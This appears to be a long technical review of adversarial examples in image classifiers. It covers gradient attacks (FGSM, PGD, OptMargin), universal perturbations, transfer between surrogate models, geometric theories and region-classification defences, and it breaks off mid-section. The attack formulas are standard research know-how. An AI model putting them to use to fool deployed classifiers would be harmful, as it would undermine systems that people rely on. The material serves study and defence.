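# Why adversarial perturbations exist in deep networks, and why surrogate models disagree about them

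## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what has to be explained?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model's output wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can make a neural network that labelled the photograph correctly assign it to an unrelated class, often with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the effect in deep networks, and researchers still disagree about its cause. They also disagree about why a perturbation computed on one network often works on a second network that the attacker never examined, and often fails on a third.

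### The classifier, its loss and the budget

An image classifier is a function from pixels to scores. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The network turns this list $x$ into one score, or logit, $z_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted class changes.

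The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, and the usual training loss for an image with correct label $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability on that label:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}},\qquad J(x,y)=-\log p_y(x).$$

Training computes the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Continuing the same calculation back to the input gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x J(x,y)$. Each entry of this vector is the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding pixel value increased. The gradient attacks below all start from this vector.

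A perturbation counts as small if its size under a chosen norm is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. With the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$, every pixel value may change by up to $\epsilon$. With the Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, the budget limits the total length of the perturbation, which an attacker can concentrate on a few pixels or spread over all of them. A less common measure counts the altered pixels. Budgets under different norms are not directly comparable. The usual maximum-norm budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps of brightness out of 255. A perturbation that uses this budget in full on all 3,072 pixel values has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. These norms make "small" precise, although neither measures what a person would notice.

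Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) points out that an untargeted attack amounts to a targeted one with a set of acceptable labels.

### How an attack finds the perturbation

Szegedy's group used a reliable but slow method to search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. This optimisation problem is hard to solve directly, so they solved a substitute, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates as minimising $c\,\|\delta\|_2^2+J(x+\delta,t)$ while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The first term penalises large perturbations, and the second favours the wrong label. An outer search adjusts the constant $c$ to find roughly the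 smallest perturbation that still works.

A much cheaper method came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Over a short distance the loss is roughly linear in the pixels, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by about $\delta\cdot\nabla_x J$. Under a maximum-norm budget, the largest increase comes from moving every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

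$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and takes one step. With $\epsilon=0.25$ on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it raised the error rate of one small network to 89.4%. A perturbation of this size is large enough to be plainly visible, but people can still read the digits without trouble.

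The loss is only roughly linear, so several small steps with a fresh gradient at each one do better than a single large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats

$$x_{s+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x_s+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_s,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips the result back to within $\epsilon$ of the original image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the same update under the name BIM, with steps of 0.15 times the budget and ten or twenty repetitions; PGD as usually run adds a random starting point inside the budget. For a targeted attack one puts the desired wrong label in place of $y$ and reverses the sign of the step.

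Both formulas require the network's gradient. An attacker who can't access the gradient of the model he wants to fool, called the target model, can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model that he has full access to, and then try it on the target. If the perturbation also fools the target, it is said to transfer.

The main defence, adversarial training, uses the same formulas to generate perturbed images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM-perturbed digits equal weight in the loss, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained instead with random noise of the same maximum size still got 86.2% or 90.4% of the FGSM examples wrong, depending on the type of noise. The 17.9% figure makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training.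 Later work mostly trains and tests with stronger attacks.

### What an explanation has to account for

Five observations recur across this literature, and a theory that covers only some of them is incomplete.

1. Very small perturbations are enough.
2. They exist near almost every input, including inputs that the network classifies with confidence.
3. Random noise of the same size rarely has any effect.
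4. Perturbations transfer between networks with different architectures and between networks with different training data.
5. One fixed perturbation can change a network's prediction on most images.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues took randomly chosen photographs and found perturbations that made AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet recognition contest the year before, classify every one as an "ostrich". The typical change, averaged over 64 images, was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, less than two brightness steps out of 255. They reported that their search for perturbations succeeded for every network and every sample they tried.

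Later, larger tests confirm that such perturbations are common. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack within a stated budget. They use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A conventionally trained network with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images has a robust accuracy of 0.00% at 8/255. If adversarial examples were rare and hard to find, some images should have survived, but the attacks succeeded on every image the network had classified correctly, even typical ones.

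The early evidence on transfer is more mixed than its reputation suggests. Szegedy and colleagues trained several digit classifiers on MNIST, some linear and some with hidden layers, then computed minimal perturbations for each and tested them on the others. They measured size as the root-mean-square change per pixel. Perturbations from a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units on 20.3% of images, while perturbations from the smaller network fooled the larger one on 6.6%. Perturbations from a heavily regularised linear classifier fooled both deeper networks on just under half of the images, but they had to be more than twice as large as the deeper networks' own. Gaussian noise of size 0.1, also larger than the deeper networks' own perturbations, fooled neither network.

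To address the other part of the question, they split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half.

| Size of change (root mean square) | Error of the second network on perturbations from the first | Error of the second network on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.06 (minimal) | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 (same perturbations, scaled up) | 43% | 2.7% |

At minimal size, transfer across training sets barely exceeded the effect of noise. Scaling the same perturbations up by about two thirds made them work on 43% of images, while equally large noise still did almost nothing. A minimal perturbation may stop just past the first network's boundary, so that even a slight difference between the two boundaries makes it fail on the second network. The direction of the perturbations therefore carried over between networks, even though the exact distance to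 the boundary differed. This is hard to explain if adversarial examples are accidents of one training run, because the two networks shared no training images. It is one of the findings behind the later proposal that perturbations contain real information about the classes.

The fifth observation comes from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which describes an algorithm that searches for a single vector $v$ that would change a network's prediction on most natural images. The algorithm starts from $v=0$ and goes through a set of images one at a time. Wherever the current $v$ leaves the prediction unchanged, the algorithm computes the smallest extra vector that moves that image across the decision boundary, adds it to $v$, and shrinks the sum to fit the budget. It makes several passes and stops once $v$ changes the prediction on a large enough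 share of the set.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on the separate set of 50,000 validation images. Each perturbation could change a pixel value by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. Across six architectures, a single perturbation per network changed the predicted label on 77.8% (VGG-19) to 93.7% (VGG-F) of the validation images. These percentages include changes to labels that were already wrong, so they are not quite error rates. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, changed the label on more than 30% of the validation images.

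On the CaffeNet network, the universal perturbation changed 85% of labels at a Euclidean length of 2,000, while random vectors of that length changed 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random vector would need to be about ten times as long to cross the boundary for most images. They argued that a universal perturbation would need to be roughly that long too if the boundary near one image were unrelated to the boundary near another.

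For many images, they computed the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, which is perpendicular to it, and found that these directions cluster in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have. A random vector of length 2,000 drawn from the 100 leading directions of that subspace changed the label on nearly 38% of new images. This rate is well below that of the optimised perturbation but almost four times that of unrestricted noise. The directions in which the network is vulnerable are therefore largely shared across images.

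Universal perturbations also transfer partly between networks. A perturbation computed on one of the six architectures changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of labels on another. The rate depended on which network was the surrogate. The VGG-19 perturbation worked on 58.0% of images for ResNet-152, while the ResNet-152 perturbation worked on 45.5% for VGG-19. A single network can have several universal perturbations. Reordering the images in the algorithm produced perturbations for GoogLeNet that were nearly orthogonal to one another and still worked. Further training on such perturbations helped only a little. For VGG-F, the success rate of a newly computed perturbation dropped from 93.7% to 76.2%, and it was 80.0% after a second round of training.

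### How far the problem persists

All those networks are old, and none was trained with the modern form of adversarial training. Defences have improved a good deal since then, as the best leaderboard entries over the years show.

| Test set and maximum-norm budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Conventional training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
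| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best listed in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best listed, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Conventional training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The 2018 and 2020 rows come from an older version of the ranking, in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, and the others come from the newer tables of Croce and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same network first on CIFAR-10. The ranking covers only models its maintainers have added, so a higher figure may exist elsewhere.

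Even the best CIFAR-10 model gets about 94% of clean images right and loses 20 points to changes of at most eight brightness steps. On ImageNet, the loss is 19 points for changes of at most four. These robust accuracies are upper limits, because a stronger attack could only lower them. The older table gives some reason for caution, since four of its defences kept less than 2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

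Robust models are also still less accurate on clean images than conventionally trained ones. The table only partly shows this because its rows compare different architectures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the listed models with conventionally trained networks of exactly the same architecture, where published figures allowed it. On average, the robust versions were less accurate by 7.9 points on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

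## Is high-dimensional geometry enough to explain them?

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and several of the oldest explanations of adversarial examples rely mainly on this high dimensionality. If dimensionality alone explained adversarial examples, every accurate image classifier would be vulnerable, regardless of its design or training.

### Many small changes that add up

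Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score $w\cdot x$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes this score by $w\cdot\eta$. As in FGSM, the most damaging choice under a maximum-norm budget is $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ pixel values and weights of average size $m$,

$$w\cdot\eta=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon m n.$$

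The change allowed per pixel stays the same as $n$ grows, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to $n$.

Suppose all 3,072 weights have size $m$, some positive and some negative, and the budget is 8/255. The sign-matched perturbation moves the score by $3{,}072\times 0.0314\,m$, or about $96m$. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of $n$ random signs typically has size $\sqrt n$, which is about 55 here, so the score moves by only about $1.7m$. Noise would have to be 55 times as large per pixel to match the attack, which is more than the whole range from black to white. This arithmetic explains why tiny perturbations are enough and why noise of equal size does almost nothing.

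Deep networks are nonlinear, but most are built from nearly linear parts. The common ReLU unit, for example, passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers choose such units because they are easy to train, but that the same near-linearity makes the networks vulnerable. When they increased $\epsilon$ along the attack direction for a deep digit classifier, the class scores followed straight segments. They also proposed that attacks transfer because networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that hurts one should hurt the others. On perturbed digits that both a deep network and a shallow linear classifier got wrong, the linear classifier chose the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for a strongly nonlinear classifier was 54.3%.

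*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption directly. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. The line from a test image in the FGSM direction crossed many regions, more than a line in a random direction did. The paper treats this as a refutation, which seems too strong because the linear argument requires only a roughly constant slope, and the slope may change little from one region to the next. Still, a purely linear account does not predict that the slope would change more often along the attack direction than along a random one.

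Tanay and Griffin (2016) raise a more damaging objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The effect of the perturbation grows with $n$, but so does the score $w\cdot x$ that it has to overcome, so their ratio stays constant. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which gave about fifty times as many dimensions, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the added dimensions did not make the problem worse.

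The objection holds when the evidence for a class is spread over all the pixels, as in an enlarged digit, because the pixels' contributions to the score then add up as consistently as the perturbation's do. If the pixels' contributions mostly cancelled, the score would grow only like $\sqrt n$ and the perturbation's effect would eventually exceed it. The linear argument therefore requires both high dimension and weights that are poorly aligned with the images.

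Tanay and Griffin also constructed a classification problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100×100-pixel image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the noise. Moving an image along the classifier's gradient to the decision boundary turns the right half grey, and moving it further produces a real member of the other class. Fooling this linear classifier therefore requires a change that a person would see, even though the input has 10,000 dimensions.

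### A boundary that leans over the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. Training images provide almost no information about how the decision boundary should run along a direction in which they hardly vary. The boundary can therefore tilt far toward that direction and pass very close to every image while still separating the two classes.

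They calculated how little accuracy is lost by tilting the boundary. If the data are normally distributed with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. The same tilt reduces the distance from a typical image to the boundary to about $\cos 81^\circ/\cos 9^\circ$ of its original value, or roughly a sixth. Tilting further brings the boundary as close as one likes. Random noise still fails to change the label, because it rarely points along the few directions that matter.

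In experiments with linear classifiers, strong adversarial examples came from overfitting. Weak regularisation, meaning a small penalty on large weights, let the boundary tilt to fit stray training images, and stronger regularisation straightened it. This remedy doesn't work as well for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported that dropout, pretraining and averaging over several models give no significant protection. Adversarial training does help. On the tilting account, this is because the training supplies labelled points in the directions where ordinary data have almost no variance. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, citing as evidence that perturbed images stay closer to the natural ones when the network was trained against stronger attacks.

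### Leaving the data manifold, and staying on it

Natural images fill only a tiny part of pixel space. Researchers picture that part as a manifold, a curved surface where a few numbers, such as a digit's slant or stroke thickness, specify each image. According to the off-manifold account, training determines what a network does on this surface but leaves its behaviour elsewhere unconstrained, so an attack succeeds by moving an image off the surface.

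Testing this requires knowing where the manifold is. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, generated letters from 1,000 fonts by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them, so they knew the manifold exactly. They attacked small convolutional networks with PGD and then searched for the point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, which means the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. They got the same result on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where they could only approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

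Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. They changed the few numbers that describe an image in a generative model, rather than its pixels, and trained the model on a single class so that the true label would stay the same. These attacks also worked, but the examples were much harder to find. The changes looked different too, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. Stutz and colleagues class these examples as ordinary generalisation errors, and training on them improved accuracy on clean images. So leaving the manifold is the easy way to fool a network, but not the only way. The evidence is weaker outside the synthetic letters, because a learned generative model may itself stray from the true manifold.

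In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network on an artificial problem, telling which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lay on. The spheres had radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But when the researchers searched along the inner sphere, without leaving the data distribution, they found errors close to almost every point, at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

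### Why a large region has almost no interior

This combination looks contradictory because intuitions from two or three dimensions fail in high dimensions. The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so in $n$ dimensions a typical coordinate has size $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.018 for $n=3{,}072$. The points at right angles to an axis form an equator, and in that many dimensions nearly the whole surface lies within a few hundredths of it, whichever axis we choose. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

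Now take one hemisphere and add every point within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. The enlarged set covers at least

$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

of the sphere. With $n=3{,}072$ and $\epsilon=0.05$ this is 98.7%. With $\epsilon=0.1$ it is everything except about one part in seven million, although two random points are typically 1.4 apart.

The isoperimetric inequality extends the result to other shapes. Its familiar form states that a ball has the least surface area for its volume. The version for the sphere states that any set covering half the surface, however jagged or scattered, grows at least as much under this kind of enlargement as a hemisphere does.

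A classifier divides the sphere into one region per class, and at most one region can cover more than half. For any other class, the points outside its region cover at least half the sphere, so all but one part in seven million of the sphere is within 0.1 of a point outside the region. Most points in the region are therefore within 0.1 of a different label, unless the region is small enough to fit into that remainder. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the boundary or how the classifier works.

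### What the theorems assume about the data

Gilmer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to errors. If a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Cutting it to one in ten million only raises the distance to about 0.23. They trained 60 networks of three very different designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances came close to the best the theorem allows. On this dataset, then, the only way to push errors away is to have far fewer of them.

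The theorem does not constrain a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist for the spheres. A simple network with squared units learned to separate the spheres perfectly from unlimited data. When trained on a million examples, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range required for zero error. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for the spheres. Dimension did matter in practice, since the attack found no errors in the trained ReLU network when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

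Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allow any distribution of data that isn't too concentrated. Their theorem for images concerns the cube in which every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Take a class $c$ to which the classifier gives at most half the cube, and let $U_c$ be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread. A random member of the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

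$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

For evenly spread data and $\epsilon=1$ this exceeds 99.9%, in a cube whose diagonal for CIFAR-10 is 55 long.

Whether the bound is useful depends on $U_c$. At the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5, the bound falls to zero once the density exceeds about 15 times that of evenly spread data. A class that used only half the range of each pixel value would have a density of at least $2^{3072}$, or more than $10^{924}$, and real photographs occupy far less of the space than that. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate their result with $\epsilon=10$ on larger images, but even then the bound is above zero only for densities up to about $10^{274}$. For the maximum norm at 8/255, this form of the bound gives no guarantee even if the data are perfectly evenly spread. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that a problem's vulnerability depends more on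 the distribution of the data than on its dimension.

Gilmer and colleagues examined how far errors could be from real handwritten digits. Digits vary mostly along a few directions, so one can put 1% of them into a hypothetical error set far from the rest. Such a set lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A standard convolutional network, with a slightly lower error rate of 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The errors could have been five times farther away, so something besides geometry must account for the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

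The isoperimetric argument can work without the assumption about photographs if it is applied to noisy copies of a single image. When the noise is Gaussian, the copies have a known distribution, whatever the distribution of natural images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the Gaussian version of the inequality, in which half-spaces grow least among sets of a given probability when expanded by a fixed distance. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value makes a network misclassify 1% of the copies of a CIFAR-10 image. The noise has a length of about 5.5, but at least half the copies must lie within $0.1\times 2.33$, or about 0.23, of an error. This argument applies to trained networks on real images, but it does not explain why the network errs under noise at all, and its result concerns the noisy copies rather than the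 clean photograph.

### Networks with random weights

Other theorems assume nothing about the data distribution, but they assume that the network's weights are random, as they are before training. The simplest case is a linear score $w\cdot x$ with random weights. The contributions to the score mostly cancel, so the distance from $x$ to the boundary, $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$, is only about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ for an input with $d$ values. For a photograph with 3,072 values, that is 1.8% of its length $\|x\|$. Tanay and Griffin's objection fails here because the score grows more slowly with $d$ than the change that the perturbation causes.

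Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved that deep, fully connected ReLU networks behave in much the same way. Bartlett and colleagues (2021) and Montanari and Wu (2023) then relaxed the conditions on layer width. Image classifiers are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) tightened the bound on the distance.

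| Result | Type of network | Perturbation length, up to constants and logarithms | Conditions, besides random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Shacham | Fully connected, ReLU | $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ | Fixed depth; each layer narrower than the one before |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected | $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ | No exponential gap between layer widths |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected | $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ | No condition on width |
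| Daniely | Convolutional | $\|x\|/\sqrt c$, with $c$ channels per position; shorter for typical inputs | Symmetric activations, or ReLU with Gaussian weights and fixed depth |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional | $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, with $d$ counting all input values | Gaussian weights; fixed depth; smooth activations, so no ReLU; limits on the number of channels |

Daniely's proof uses the fact that, if the distribution of the weights is the same in every direction, rotating the input has the same effect as drawing a new random network. With symmetric activations, the score is positive for half of all rotations and negative for the other half. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that almost every input is close to one whose score has the opposite sign. The proof doesn't show how to find that nearby input. The relevant dimension is also the number of channels at each position,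 and a colour photograph has only three, which is too few for the theorem to guarantee anything useful.

Daniely and Mehalel's proof comes close to a rigorous version of the linearity argument. With high probability, the network's output at the input is at most some constant $a$, and its gradient there has length at least $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$. Moving that distance against the gradient therefore lowers the output by at least $\tfrac{2a}{C}\cdot\tfrac{2C}{3}=\tfrac{4a}{3}$, which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. They show that a single gradient step also works, with probability at least 0.95. Their conditions also fit photographs badly. Every layer, including the input, needs a number of channels at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions, and the number of channels may not increase much from one layer to the next.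 Practical image networks start with one or three channels and widen quickly; the small ones that Stutz and colleagues attacked went to 16, 32 and 64.

These theorems show that a network can be vulnerable before it has learned anything. They don't carry over to trained networks, because training changes the weights so that the score on real images becomes large and consistent. Daniely cites proofs for trained networks, but only those of depth two.

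### Too few examples, or too much computation

Even if a robust classifier exists, training may fail to find it. Daniely credits Schmidt and colleagues with showing that robust training can require far more examples than ordinary training.

Even when the dimension and data distribution are fixed, the number of training examples can determine how easily a classifier is fooled. Suppose each of 3,072 coordinates averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3. If the weight vector is a single labelled example from the first class, the noise in the weights cancels out over so many coordinates, and the classifier gets practically every clean input right. But an attacker who moves each coordinate by 0.5, far less than the noise, can shift the classifier's score by $0.5\sum_i|w_i|$. The noise in the weights doesn't cancel in this sum, and the classifier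 gets more than 90% of inputs wrong. If the weight vector is instead the average of ten examples, an attack of the same size fools the classifier on almost no inputs.

This fits the sphere experiment, where the right network needed unlimited data to learn a perfect boundary. We can't infer from this how many more photographs a network would need, because photographs aren't Gaussian clusters.

Bubeck and colleagues, again by Daniely's account, describe problems in which robust training needs more computation than ordinary training. In such a problem, a robust classifier could exist and the data could be enough to identify it, but no fast algorithm would find it. The argument is hard to test on image networks because when training fails, we can't easily tell whether the problem is computationally hard or the method is poor. Adversarial training has at least shown that ordinary computing power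 can achieve partial robustness.

### Trained networks and human vision

The isoperimetric theorems need data that spread over many dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that CIFAR-10 images of one class vary in only about 20 dimensions, whereas the region that a standard network confidently assigns to that class extends in about 3,060. With $n=20$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula for the enlarged hemisphere guarantees that it covers only 43% of the sphere, which is less than the half it covered before it was enlarged. Concentration among the images is therefore far too weak to put an error next to every one of them, and the high dimension that matters is that of the regions the network has learned.

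Adversarial training tests the geometric explanation more directly. If geometry made every accurate CIFAR-10 classifier vulnerable to perturbations of size 8/255, adversarially trained classifiers would be as vulnerable as the rest. But robust accuracy on the RobustBench ranking ranges from zero to 73.71% at that perturbation size. For the limit to hold, a stronger attack would have to reduce the higher figure to nearly zero. Geometry may still impose a limit for larger perturbations, or for classifiers closer to perfect accuracy.

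The theorems of Gilmer and Shafahi hold for any rule that divides up the input space, including the one a person uses to sort photographs. If photographs met the theorems' assumptions, people would have adversarial examples at the same distances as networks do. Salvatore and colleagues write that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, or at least that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people. The second claim is safer, because nobody has searched the neighbourhood of a photograph for human errors the way PGD searches it for a network's. PGD needs the gradient, which an attacker can compute for a network but not for a person.

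## What do decision boundaries look like around clean and perturbed inputs?

Researchers find a trained network's decision boundary near an image by moving away from the image in many directions and noting where the predicted class changes. The boundary has to be measured for each network because theorems about high-dimensional space only limit how far away it can be. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) took these measurements around both clean and perturbed images. They first broke a defence that examined only a small neighbourhood of each input, then examined a larger one.

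### A vote among nearby points

Cao and Gong (2017) proposed region classification as a defence in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. They took a handwritten 0 and used a strong attack to make nine adversarial examples, one for each wrong digit. They then drew 10,000 random points from a small hypercube around each example and ran them through the network. The network labelled most of the points around each example 0, the correct class.

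Region classification therefore labels an input by a majority vote over the network's predictions at random points in a hypercube centred on that input. If the hypercube is too small, the vote still misclassifies adversarial examples, and if it is too large, the vote starts to misclassify clean images. Cao and Gong chose the largest size at which the vote was still as accurate as the plain network on clean validation images. Targeted attacks that always fooled the plain network then succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. Doubling the perturbations on MNIST could raise the success rate to 64%.

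The vote's success also implies that the boundary bends around the adversarial example, leaving the wrong class with the smaller part of the neighbourhood. An attack that minimises its perturbation stops just past the boundary. If the boundary there were flat, slightly less than half of random steps would cross back and the wrong label would narrowly win, but the correct label usually wins.

He and colleagues objected that the hypercube has a fixed size and is small in every direction. An attacker can evade the vote by moving the input a little further past the boundary, so that most points in the hypercube also get the wrong label.

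### OptMargin, an attack that leaves a margin

Their attack, OptMargin, looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network wrong at twenty points at once. Each point corresponds to a shifted copy of the network, $f_i(x)=f(x+v_i)$, where the shift $v_i$ stays fixed throughout the attack. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attack minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_{i=1}^{20}\ell_i(x'),\qquad \ell_i(x')=\max\Big(0,\;z_y(x'+v_i)-\max_{j\neq y}z_j(x'+v_i)\Big).$$

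The loss $\ell_i$ is the correct class's lead over the other classes in copy $i$. It falls to zero as soon as that copy is wrong, so the attack gains nothing by pushing it further.

Mathematically, the twenty copies are an ensemble, because they are different functions of the same image and the attack adds up their losses. But unlike separately trained surrogates, they all share one set of weights, so fooling them all means finding a region of inputs that a single network misclassifies.

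One of the shifts is zero, which ensures that the network also misclassifies the adversarial example itself. The other nineteen are random vectors of equal length, which He et al. made orthogonal so that a random perturbation would be likely to fall between them. This is only a rough justification, since the vectors span just nineteen of 3,072 dimensions and a random step has only about 0.6% of its squared length in them. The attack still works on random points it never tested. This is expected near a smooth boundary, because moving straight away from the boundary increases the distance to it in most directions.

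The table compares OptMargin with FGSM and with OptBrittle and OptStrong, two versions of an earlier optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, on normally trained networks. OptBrittle stops as soon as the label changes, while OptStrong continues until the wrong class's logit leads by 40.

| Attack | MNIST: mean change | MNIST: accuracy of the vote | CIFAR-10: mean change | CIFAR-10: accuracy of the vote |
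|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99% | 0 | 93% |
| OptBrittle | 0.073 | 95% | 0.824 | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |
| OptStrong | 0.214 | not tested | 2.86 | not tested |
| FGSM | 0.219 | 16% | 8.00 | 16% |

The changes are root-mean-square distances per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST and 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10. The accuracies come from samples of 100 test images.

On CIFAR-10, OptMargin's perturbations were 37% larger than OptBrittle's, and region classification's accuracy dropped from 71% to 5%. The perturbations were still small, with a mean change of 1.13 brightness steps. This corresponds to a Euclidean length of about 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, half the usual limit. The random noise used in region classification is about 2.6 times as large, but the vote rarely restores the correct label. On MNIST, OptMargin's perturbations were twice as large as OptBrittle's,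 which made them visible, but the digits remained easy to read.

OptMargin also reduced the vote to 5% accuracy on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. This is weak evidence against adversarial training, because the attack has no fixed budget and enlarges the perturbation until it works. The mean perturbation size was 4.08, 3.6 times as large as on the normal network and above the usual Euclidean budget.

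### Distances in a thousand directions

To see what the hypercube had missed, He and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary in many random directions. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose 1,000 of the 3,072 possible orthogonal directions. They moved along each in steps of 2 brightness units (root mean square) until the predicted class changed, then recorded the distance and the new class. For MNIST, they followed 784 orthogonal directions forwards and backwards, in steps of 0.02.

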